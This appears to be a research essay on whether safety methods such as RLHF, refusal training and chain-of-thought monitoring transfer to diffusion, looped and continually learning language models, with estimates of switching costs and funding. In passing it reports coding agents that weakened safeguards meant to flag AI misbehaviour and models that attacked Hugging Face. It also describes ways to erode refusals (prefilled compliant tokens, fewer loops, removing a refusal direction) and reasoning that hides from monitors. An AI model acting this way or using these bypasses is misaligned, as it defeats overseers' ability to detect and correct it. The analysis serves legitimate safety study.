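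The estimate of how much computing power a successor needs is just as important. If Pachocki is right that progress follows computing power, a successor will probably need a large data centre, and only a few companies will be able to build it. These companies have customers, safety teams and regulators, so a poor fit with existing safety methods could delay them, as people worried about lock-in expect. If Byrnes is right that one graphics chip is enough, a poor fit could not cause this delay. Nobody has built such a system, so his figure is a guess based on his understanding of the brain.

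### The facts that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement depends on how well safety methods transfer. If RLHF, filters and monitors work about as well on a successor, they give the current paradigm little advantage, and Byrnes's fear is also mostly mistaken. If they don't transfer, developers who can't release a model without them may stay with the current paradigm, while those who can may build the successor without adequate protection. People who want to keep present models because their reasoning is readable already assume that at least one safety method, reading that reasoning, would not transfer fully.

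Any change of paradigm requires new software and training runs, and perhaps new chips. Alignment work entrenches the current paradigm only if safety adds enough expense or delay to the switch to change what developers do. Those who attribute the paradigm's persistence to chips and computing power expect safety to add little by comparison.

Finally, a law that required readable reasoning could keep out a successor even if developers were willing to pay for new safety tools. People who value that reasoning might welcome such a law, while those worried about entrenchment would see it as the clearest case of it. Byrnes expects that rules won't constrain the successor at all, but only because he thinks almost anyone could afford to train it.

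## Which safety methods carry over to other designs

Every safety method in use assumes something about the model. A new design creates problems for the methods whose assumptions it breaks, but the others may still work, so developers could keep some of their safety work and redo the rest.

The table compares the main methods on three kinds of design. State-space models such as Mamba, which share a column with looped models, compress the text so far into a running state of fixed size. But they still write one token at a time and give each token a probability, so they break few of the methods' assumptions.

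| Method | What it assumes | Text diffusion model | Looped or state-space model | Continually learning system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and its variants | Developers can compute an answer's probability | Works with an estimated probability | Needs no change to the probability | Needs repeating as the model or its users' wishes change |
| Refusal training | The model runs the way it ran in training | Has to hold in any writing order and at any step | Weakens if a looped model runs fewer loops | Later learning can erode it |
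| Output filters | There is finished text to check | Work once the text stops changing | Work on the text as before | Still work, because they sit outside the model |
| Behavioural tests | The tested system is the one in use | Work as before | Hold only for the number of loops tested | Go out of date |
| Interpretability tools | The model's internals have a familiar layout | Some work between steps, fewer within them | Some work on every loop; tools that read attention don't fit state-space models | Need checking again after each update |
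| Reading the chain of thought | Long reasoning passes through readable text | Worked about as well on the one large model tested | Weakens on some tasks as loops increase | Habits of reasoning may change after release |

### Preference training without exact probabilities

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a single pass through the network computes them all. A masked diffusion model starts from blanks and can fill them in any order. Ten blanks can be filled in 3,628,800 orders, and the exact probability of the answer depends on all of them. Researchers therefore substitute the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never higher than the true log-probability. They estimate it by hiding random parts of an answer and measuring how well the model restores them.

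The best-documented case is LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) applied DPO to it by putting the ELBO where DPO normally has a log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[B_{\pi}(y_w)-B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big]-\beta\big[B_{\pi}(y_l)-B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. B_π is the ELBO estimate under the model in training, B_ref is the estimate under the frozen starting model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As in RLHF, β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Training lowers the loss 𝓛 by raising the preferred answer's score above the rejected answer's, with both scores measured relative to the starting model.

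The substitution introduces error because every B is estimated from random samples, and the error can obscure the preference. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), this noise makes training extremely unstable. *LLaDA 1.5* spreads its samples over many proportions of hidden text, which gives a steadier estimate than taking several samples at one proportion. It also hides the same tokens when scoring an answer under both models, so that much of the error cancels. For example, if each estimate has a typical error of 2, the difference between two estimates has a typical error of about 2.8 when their errors are unrelated, but only about 0.9 when the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

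*A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the resulting model improved consistently on maths, code and alignment benchmarks. LLaDA came out in 2025 and *LLaDA 1.5* that May, so the adaptation took less than five months. By October, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) had adapted another method, KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. These were research models, and a company would have had to do much more testing before releasing one to customers. Even so, this record makes it hard to argue that preference training prevents the adoption of diffusion models.

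Developers have also changed tuning algorithms several times without leaving the current paradigm. Early RLHF, including InstructGPT, used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. DPO followed in 2023, and *Safe at the Margins* (2025) notes its use in training Llama 3. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) applies a newer algorithm, GRPO, to safety. GRPO scores each answer against others the model wrote for the same prompt.

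Developers can keep using preference data after they replace the training algorithm. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes how a safety training record can pair a request with two answers, a refusal marked as preferred and a harmful reply marked as rejected. Such a record doesn't refer to a transformer, so a developer could reuse it on a diffusion model.

However, diffusion models still learn from large amounts of text before tuning, and a more distant successor might not. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF, its AI-judged version and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, all rely on pretraining followed by tuning. As a result, they share almost all of their weaknesses. A successor that dropped pretraining could therefore cast doubt on all three.

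### Refusals that depend on order and depth

Refusal training in ordinary models mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to left-to-right training. Early tokens influence everything after them and so receive the strongest correction, while later ones keep more of the untuned model's behaviour. Given the first four tokens of a compliant reply, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 47.5% of harmful requests. Penalising the tokens that the untuned model favoured cut this to 0.2%, with little change on most ordinary benchmarks.

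A diffusion model may write the middle of an answer first, so its refusals can't depend on the opening words alone. *A2D* (2025) tested models from the LLaDA family with three writing orders: left to right, most confident tokens first, and random. In every order, the effect of safety training faded as the model filled in more of the answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Token Positions* that the signs of a refusal were strongest in the early steps and at the start of the response. Their method, which needs no retraining, fixes the refusal words in place if the model keeps tending towards a refusal in the early steps. It reduced successful attacks on LLaDA and Dream, another diffusion model.

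Diffusion models therefore have a new form of the weakness that refusals have in ordinary models. Diffusion models don't learn from left to right, so Bach and colleagues' explanation can't fully account for the weakness. Another possible cause is that most refusals in the training data come at the start of an answer, which would affect any model trained on that data.

Looped models have a different problem, because the operator can change the number of loops after training. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone runs fewer loops to save money. With two loops instead of its usual four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking still solved 69% of a set of school maths problems, down from 78%, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. For the larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking,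 that share rose only from 3.5% to 5.4% at two loops, but reached 34.4% at one.

The shallow models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. A simple classifier reading Ouro-1.4B's internal state scored 0.960 at telling them apart after one loop and 0.982 after four (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The later loops turn that distinction into a refusal. When the researchers removed a single direction from the model's internal state at full depth, its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 95% to 13%.

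Letting the model set its own number of loops didn't help, because it ran almost as many on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. But safety training at randomly chosen depths kept Huginn's rate of harmful help at or below 4% at every depth from 1 to 32 loops, compared with up to 19.4% after ordinary safety training. It didn't reduce accuracy at full depth. Refusal training can therefore carry over to looped models, but only if the developer knows that depth matters, because testing an ordinarily trained model at the standard depth would not have revealed the problem.

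### Filters and tests from outside the model

An ordinary text filter can check a looped model's answers, and Azizi and colleagues used one, Qwen3Guard, in their tests. They first had to discard garbled answers, because the filter can mistake useless text for harmful help. With a diffusion model, a filter that normally checks an answer as it appears would have to wait until the text stopped changing. Filters that rely on activation probes would need new probes.

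Behavioural tests carry over nearly as well, since developers can run them on any system that takes a request and gives an answer. But a test result for the looped models can become misleading even though the weights never change. Developers usually report one safety score, measured at full depth. If they later serve the model at half depth and check only its maths and coding, they will miss the loss of safety.

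### DiffusionGemma

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest look at one safety method on a new design. Researchers at Google DeepMind compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model DeepMind adapted it from, to find out whether people could still follow the new model's reasoning.

DiffusionGemma processes the prompt once and then fills a canvas, a block of text that starts as random tokens. At each step it uses the whole canvas to predict a token for every position. It keeps the tokens predicted with fairly high confidence and replaces the others with new random ones. This takes up to 48 steps, though 12 to 16 are usually enough. The model then adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts the next one, so it still generates a long answer from left to right, one canvas at a time.

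Each step also passes on a vector for every position, and these vectors made the model look opaque. Suppose the model gives "cat" a 70% chance and "dog" a 30% chance at some position. The canvas can show only one of the two words, but the vector is 0.7 times the model's internal vector for "cat" plus 0.3 times the one for "dog", so the next step can take both into account. If nobody can read these vectors, all 48 steps form one hidden chain of computation. On that assumption, a program that counts the operations put DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth at no more than 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure of 21,235 for Gemma 4.

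The researchers then tested whether the model needed the unreadable part by rebuilding each vector to carry information about only a few likely tokens. Keeping the eight most probable tokens, or every token with a probability above 3%, was enough to match the original model on coding, maths and science benchmarks. A person can read a list that short. If those lists count as readable, the hidden chain is only one step long, and the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

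But a list of real words can still be meaningless, so the researchers checked what the lists contained on 800 user prompts. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled a word at or near the same position in the final text, even in the earliest steps. These tokens were mostly guesses at the answer. The eight-token lists contained many unexplained tokens in the late steps, when the model already gave one token a high probability. The unexplained tokens were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some carried hidden reasoning, and they call their argument for the lower figure "not airtight".

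DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally easy to monitor on OpenAI's published monitorability tests, even though DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter, which usually makes monitoring harder. However, the answers in these tests ran over many canvases, and the reasoning from one canvas to the next is as visible as in an ordinary model. The result is much weaker evidence about how well we can monitor what happens inside a single canvas.

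The model does some things that an ordinary model can't. When it was told to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining, it first wrote 9. It then worked out the explanation further down the canvas and went back to change the answer to 8, which is correct. In another task, it had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" for any 3 in the units place. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it, so someone who saw only the finished text would miss a digit that the calculation needed.

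Engels and colleagues warn that future models may be much harder to read. DiffusionGemma forms its vectors in a way that pulls them towards real words, but another design might not. A larger canvas could hold a whole chain of reasoning, and heavy reinforcement learning on results could make the vectors more opaque. A monitor that read the lists at every step would also have far more text to process, and nobody has tried one in a real product.

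The study still gives a reason not to reject a design based on the first estimate of its opaque serial depth. A rule that capped this depth at, say, twice that of Gemma 4 would ban or allow DiffusionGemma depending on whether the regulator counted lists of guesses as readable text. The researchers needed an interpretability tool developed for ordinary transformers to argue that the lists should count. The same tool worked poorly on the layers within a step, and the researchers don't know why.

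### Looped models and models that reason in vectors

ByteDance's looped model Ouro let researchers test directly whether more looping makes a model's written reasoning less informative. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave the model questions with the user's guess, which was the right answer. They told it to use the guess without saying so, then measured how often a monitor could detect this from the reasoning.

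More loops made the model's reasoning harder to monitor on three of eight tasks and hardly changed monitorability on the other five. When the smaller Ouro model went from four loops to eight, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. In one puzzle, the reasoning referred to the user's guess 22 times with four loops, six times with six loops and never with eight. Shorter output and lower accuracy don't explain the decline, because the model wrote no less overall and its accuracy held up on most tasks.

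ByteDance trained Ouro to run four loops, so the fall at six and eight loops may come partly from running it outside its normal range, not just from the extra depth. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which always loops twice, did no worse than ordinary models. With no instruction to hide anything, it averaged 81%, compared with 67% to 77% for six ordinary models of similar size or depth. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in training data and abilities, but it fits Raschka's view that looping adds hidden computation in much the same way as extra ordinary layers do.

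Some looped designs could have much more opaque serial depth than their number of loops suggests. To save memory, they let early loops on a new token read what late loops computed for previous tokens. Information can then return to the start of the stack without passing through a written token. Writing tokens still gives the model time to reason, but the tokens no longer have to contain the reasoning. A limit on loops per token therefore doesn't limit opaque serial depth over a whole answer.

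In one respect, looped models are easier to inspect than ordinary ones. Researchers often try to read a model's intermediate results by feeding them to the part of the network that chooses the next token. This is only an approximation in an ordinary transformer, because that part never learned to handle input from the middle layers. In a looped model, every loop ends at the same point in the network as the final loop, whose output that part did learn to handle. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues used this to follow eight models loop by loop in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). In six of them, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer had settled by the end of the first loop. Huginn was slower, with 33% of its tokens settled in the first loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

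Other tools don't transfer as well. Olszowiec and colleagues cite work in which a more elaborate reading method broke down at the boundaries between Ouro's loops and lasted for only about two loops in Huginn. They also found large differences between looped designs, so a tool that works on one may fail on another. Models that receive the prompt only once produced broken or unrelated text when they added strong random noise to the models' internal state, while models that reread the prompt on every loop barely reacted to much stronger noise.

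Some models go further than looping and replace written reasoning with a few internal vectors. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared two of these, CODI and SIM-CoT, with a model that writes out its reasoning. All three had about a billion parameters. They asked each question with and without a hint to see when the hint changed the answer, then tested which monitors could detect the hint's influence from the hinted version alone.

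A classifier that read the model's activations as it answered was the most reliable monitor across tasks, and it worked on every kind of model. Reading written reasoning worked as well on maths, because the written steps often didn't match an answer the model had copied. Translating the vectors back into words and training a monitor on the translations closed the gap on maths, but not on everyday questions where many explanations are plausible.

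This is encouraging if a successor reasons in vectors. However, the researchers trained the classifier on examples where they already knew whether the model had relied on the hint. Developers rarely have such examples of the harms that worry them most. But when the reasoning is written out, a person can notice something unexpected without knowing what to look for.

### When a method runs but no longer predicts

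Some safety researchers expect most of their work to survive a change of paradigm because it applies to learning systems in general, not just language models. Tests that use only inputs and outputs need no changes. Many methods for limiting the harm an untrusted AI could do require only that the AI is a program running on a computer. Interpretability may partly carry over too, since any general system will need only a small part of its knowledge for a given task, and researchers can look for the active part. Once they know how to set up a good experiment, they can repeat it on the new system, perhaps with language models writing the code. These researchers see chain-of-thought research as the main exception.

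The objection is that a method can run on a new design without helping anyone predict how that design will behave. A questionnaire that identifies language models that flatter users might be useless for predicting how another kind of system treats its users. A system could also learn different behavior from the same training, or be better at recognizing when it is being tested.

A safety method can seem to carry over to a new design when it does not, as a very small experiment shows. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task in which the input sometimes leaked how to earn the reward. Classifiers reading the model's state at every loop perfectly identified what they were meant to find, which looked like a way to monitor hidden reasoning. But extra checks found that classifiers did equally well on the model before its reward training,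 and on the input before any loop had run. They were detecting the leak in the input and revealed nothing about the model's reasoning.

The safety tests on Ouro had the same weakness, since they gave a correct score for a setting that the operator might not use. In both cases, researchers found the problem with familiar tools and experiments that took relatively few resources. The methods may carry over to new designs better than the evidence that they work, so they need to be tested again on each design.

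### Systems that keep learning

Continual learning breaks more assumptions than any change of architecture, and an ordinary transformer could in principle do it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* distinguishes systems by what they retain. Some adapt only within a session. Others, such as chatbots with a memory feature, keep notes between sessions while their weights stay fixed. A third group, whose weights change in use, is the hardest to test.

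*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2026, illustrates the problem with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and follows standard security guidelines. But if it keeps learning from its users, those results go out of date, because its skills and its refusals aren't stored in separate weights. If each customer's copy learned separately, a company with 10,000 business customers would soon have 10,000 different models to test.

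At present, the developer's safety training can correct what the model learned earlier, and no further learning follows it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning after release removes the advantage of coming last and may even change a model's goals, for instance if the model reflects on its own objectives or if ideas spread between copies through a shared memory. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data also becomes less useful, because the model could learn the same material later.

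RLHF in its present form is a poor fit for such a system. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) explains that standard pipelines assume one round of alignment on a fixed set of preferences, and that developers must rerun the whole pipeline to add anything. It proposes training on current preferences with a penalty for moving away from earlier aligned versions of the model. The penalty resembles the one for drift in RLHF, except that its reference point changes over time.

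Another approach is to control what the system learns from. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) excludes the training examples that do most to push a model away from safe behaviour. With this method, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct stayed about as robustly safe as the original model. However, the test used ordinary tuning on a fixed dataset. A system learning from millions of users would receive unchecked examples, some of them from users trying to corrupt it.

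Developers could also test models continually for change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures a model's tendencies, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or accepts being shut down, and compares them with those of an earlier version. When it finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed. In one comparison, only some tendencies changed, and a single overall score would have hidden this.

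Detecting drift after it happens may be too slow for a system that millions of people use. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* therefore proposes testing how a system's behaviour develops. Researchers would give copies of the system different experiences in a closed environment and try to predict how each would eventually behave. This may be very difficult if small differences in experience lead to large differences in behaviour. Filters outside the model would still work, since they don't learn with it, but they can block only the kinds of harm that their developers trained them to recognise.

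## What a change of paradigm would cost, and where the money goes

A developer that changes designs has to rebuild some of its safety tools and test the rest again. No company has published what this would cost. A rough estimate based on figures from 2025 and 2026 is small compared with what the same companies spend on chips, data centres and training.

### What developers spend on safety methods

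Human feedback is one of the largest items and the hardest to classify. *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, a recruitment guide, puts each major developer's spending on data from people at roughly $1 billion a year. The guide credits the figure to TIME via micro1, which sells such data, so it may be too high, but vendors' sales make it plausible. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, now earns money from AI training at an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million.

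Most of this money probably goes toward improving the product. Handshake and its rivals hire lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. When a doctor marks down a wrong dose, the model becomes both more useful and safer, so the same payment covers both. Developers don't publish how much of this spending is for safety. If 10% to 50% of the work counts as safety, a major developer spends $100 million to $500 million a year on safety-related feedback.

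The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on training environments, the simulated workplaces and software in which models practise tasks. Developers want these environments mainly to make models more capable, though they can also use them to train a model not to cheat.

The remaining safety work mostly takes the time of researchers and engineers, who write tests, train classifiers and build interpretability tools. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, estimates that the leading developers together spent $400 million to $700 million on safety in 2025, and that this spending was growing by 40% to 50% a year. At that rate, they would spend about $560 million to $1.05 billion in 2026. The estimate includes RLHF, so some of the spending also improves the product.

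The wiki adds philanthropy, government and universities to reach a total of $700 million to $1.25 billion for 2025. It seems to undercount philanthropy, which it puts at $150 million to $250 million. The main funders' figures, with guesses where they publish none, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and perhaps $1.8 billion for 2026. Using the $550 million figure raises the 2025 total to between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion. Much of that pays for policy work, training programmes and theory, which would survive a change of paradigm.

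Announced budgets are an even worse guide. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the 20%. Tech Brew relays the New Yorker's report that it got around 1% to 2%.

Monitoring is expensive in a different way, because it uses computing power for as long as the model runs. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its monitors needed about 20% as much computing as the model activity they checked. At that rate, if a developer spent $15 billion a year on computing and a third of that went on activity it monitors, monitoring would cost $1 billion a year, about as much as the high estimate for all the developers' other safety work in 2026.

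But a successor would also need monitoring, so the switching cost is the cost of replacing the parts that no longer fit, not this $1 billion. OpenAI's system starts with classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token, and these would need retraining for a new design. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that look at what the model did with its tools. The investigators could stay much as they are if the new model used the same tools.

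Staff skills may also transfer more easily than the typewriter example suggests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because staff moved from other areas. This shows that a company can change what its people work on within months, but these staff moved between jobs on similar models, so it doesn't show how fast they could learn an unfamiliar design.

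### Safety's share of AI spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it on data centres and chips. Safety spending of $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion is 0.3% to 0.4% of that. If all human feedback counted as safety, and five developers each spent $1 billion on it, the share would still be below 2%. If each also spent $1 billion on monitoring, the share would rise by only about one more percentage point. The share therefore depends more on what counts as safety spending than on how accurately that spending is measured.

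Companies have also promised to spend far more on computing in the coming years. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* puts OpenAI's reported plans at approximately $750 billion through 2030. Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives a much lower headline figure of $441 billion, perhaps because it leaves out some of the contracts. One of Anthropic's smaller deals, with SpaceX, costs $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. One month's payment would cover the high estimate of what all the leading developers together spend on safety in a year, excluding monitoring.

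A single company's safety spending is more fairly compared with its research budget. R&D World reports that Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $19.5 billion. Even if Anthropic alone accounted for all $1.05 billion of developers' safety spending, that would be about 5% of its research budget.

### How much of the delay safety could explain

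A firm switches when the successor's advantage exceeds h + s, where s is again the cost of replacing the safety tools and h the cost of replacing everything else. Let v be the amount by which the successor's advantage grows each year, starting from zero. The wait before switching, T, and the part of it due to safety are then

$$T=\frac{h+s}{v},\qquad \text{safety's share of the wait}=\frac{s}{h+s}.$$

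The growth rate v cancels out of the second formula, so the share depends only on the two costs. This is convenient because nobody knows how fast a successor would improve.

If a developer about the size of Anthropic does a third of the leading developers' safety work, it spends between $190 million and $350 million a year on that work. Adding the safety part of its feedback data raises the total to between $290 million and $850 million, which is more likely to be too high than too low because it counts some feedback twice. If the successor to today's models resembled them, as a text diffusion model does, the company could reuse its preference data and many of its filters. It might have to repeat about four months of work at the lower rate, for about $100 million. If the successor dropped pretraining, the company might have to redo three years of work at the higher rate, for about $2.5 billion.

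For everything else, suppose the similar design costs $5 billion, or three months of the company's research budget, and the distant one costs $20 billion, or a year's budget. If the distant design also ran badly on existing chips, the company might lose a tenth of its $800 billion in computing commitments. That $80 billion loss would bring the total cost to $100 billion. The last column of the table assumes that the successor's advantage grows by $5 billion a year.

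| Successor | Safety tools (s) | Everything else (h) | Safety's share of the wait | Delay due to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar design, same chips | $0.1 billion | $5 billion | 2% | About a week |
| Distant design, same chips | $2.5 billion | $20 billion | 11% | Six months |
| Distant design, new chips | $2.5 billion | $100 billion | 2% | Six months |

These assumptions rest on loose estimates, and someone else could reasonably choose numbers two or three times as large. Safety would still account for less than half of the wait. To account for half in the middle case, the safety tools would have to cost $20 billion to replace, which is more than 20 years of the assumed spending at the higher rate. The chip figure is the least certain. Companies replace their chips every few years anyway, and a company that timed the change well would lose much less than $80 billion.

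A company the size of Anthropic could easily afford new safety tools. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in its accounts, and $2.5 billion is about 2% of that. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash at the end of June. A small company or a university group with a promising design could not afford $2.5 billion, so safety costs may affect who can release a successor more than whether a rich company adopts one.

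The calculation leaves out delays that more money can't prevent. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI could not have avoided that delay by spending more, because it wanted evidence from smaller runs first. A new design might need a longer pause of this kind, since its developers would have less experience of how it fails.

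### AI agents and the cost of rebuilding

AI agents do a growing share of the engineering that a change of design would require. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that for every day of human work, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work. The company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often the agents succeed without help. According to EconoTimes, in October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the agents' abilities may not have improved quite that much.

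Cheaper engineering reduces both s and h, but probably not equally. The cost of writing tests and building monitors is mostly labour, while much of the cost of replacing a model is compute for new training runs. Suppose labour makes up 80% of the cost of new safety tools and 30% of everything else, and agents halve labour costs. In the middle row of the table, the cost of safety tools then falls from $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion, and the cost of everything else falls from $20 billion to $17 billion. Safety's share of the wait drops from 11% to 8%, and the delay it causes drops from six months to less than four.

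The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, which should help anyone testing an unfamiliar design. They succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models, and a new architecture needs a lot of such code. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day.

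Safety tools are also awkward to delegate to an AI. OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. People would therefore have to check any monitors that agents build, which reduces the saving. Agents also make it cheaper to improve the current paradigm as well as to leave it. If they speed up work on present models more than work on an untested design, the successor's advantage will grow more slowly and the change of paradigm could come later.

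### Evidence that AI research has narrowed

A successor also has to attract researchers before anyone can switch to it. The best-known complaint that language models prevent this comes from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google and the creator of ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test whether AI can handle unfamiliar problems. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, he said OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by perhaps five to ten years, because it had led the top companies to stop publishing their research and because the excitement it started around language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room".

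Neither reason has much to do with safety spending, although RLHF contributed to the product that caused the excitement. His estimate also assumes that language models lead nowhere. Six months later, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason, scored about 76% on ARC, a test on which earlier language models had done badly. That result makes the supposed loss of five to ten years harder to believe, though it doesn't refute the claim that other research lost people.

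Publication data gives his complaint some support. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger and two colleagues, found that the topics of AI papers had stopped becoming more varied. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than papers from universities and had more influence, and company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. The study came out two years before InstructGPT, so RLHF's commercial success can't have caused the narrowing it found. The study also doesn't cover the period since ChatGPT, when the pull of language models became much stronger.

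Safety research is too small to have crowded out much of AI research directly. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found in 2024 that safety research made up about 2% of AI publications. But safety research may have become narrow. Oscar Delaney and two colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Human feedback and interpretability dominated, and there was little or nothing on systems designed to be safe from the start. One would expect this focus from companies that sell language models, and the sample is weaker evidence of what universities and independent researchers study.

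### Money for rival approaches

If language models had taken all the oxygen, other approaches would struggle to raise money. At least two have not.

Yann LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds systems that plan with world models. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It says its systems will be controllable and safe, and LeCun has long argued that an AI that plans within built-in limits is safer by design than a language model.

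David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, raised about $1.1 billion in spring 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which he founded to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human text. In a 2025 essay, he and Richard Sutton suggested that such systems could notice when people are unhappy and adjust. They also accepted that these systems would bring new risks, so they claimed at most partial safety by design.

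Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to have no goals of its own, and claims outright that this makes it safe by design.

Researchers working on formal guarantees try to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits in a particular setting, such as running a power grid. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, whose whole purpose is safety by design.

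LeCun and Silver raised their $2.1 billion in the first half of 2026. Generative AI companies raised $217.7 billion in the same period, double the total for all of 2025 (S&P Global, 2026), so the two best-funded rivals received about 1% as much. They still have plenty of money for research, and they raised it while investors were putting record sums into language models. The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end and want new architectures, which suggests the field is still looking for alternatives.

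### Which spending crowds out the alternatives

Safety spending and spending on rival designs are closer in size to each other than either is to spending on language models. The 2025 safety total of $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion is more than AMI Labs raised, so moving that money to research on other designs would make a real difference to that research. It is unclear whether the money would have gone there if it had not been spent on safety.

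The developers' part almost certainly would not. On 7 August, after early evidence of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to its most secure systems. OpenAI's own records show that the computing power devoted to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the following week. Work on other model classes grew by 17.2% and took up about 85% of the freed computing power. If OpenAI cut its safety budget, the money would very probably stay inside the company and go to its other models too.

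Language-model spending as a whole is more likely than safety spending to be crowding out alternatives. It pays for the chips and for most of the salaries that attract researchers, and investors considering an untested design have to compare it with companies whose sales are growing several-fold in a year. According to Williams, Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third. Safety teams, whatever their size, add little to what already draws researchers and investors to language models.

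Philanthropic money is different, because donors who care about safety could fund LawZero as easily as they fund tests of present models. LawZero's $30 million is about 5% of what the main funders gave in 2025. Some critics would shift far more. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a web page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, rejects the whole current approach to AI and calls for a "different array of formal tools". But it doesn't ask researchers to abandon present models, which it says already offer enough to study for decades. Donors also have a good reason to pay for work on the systems people use now, because mistakes there could do harm soon.

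This competition for donations may ease. Chuzeville (2026) models future giving in *AI safety philanthropic capital* and cites an estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of spending a year across all causes. Only a fraction of that spending would go to AI safety, but even 2% of the lower figure would be $740 million a year, more than the main funders gave in 2025. Approaches such as Bengio's would then compete with work on present models mostly for researchers, whose numbers can't grow as quickly as donations because they need training.

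## Whether AI safety rules favour the current paradigm

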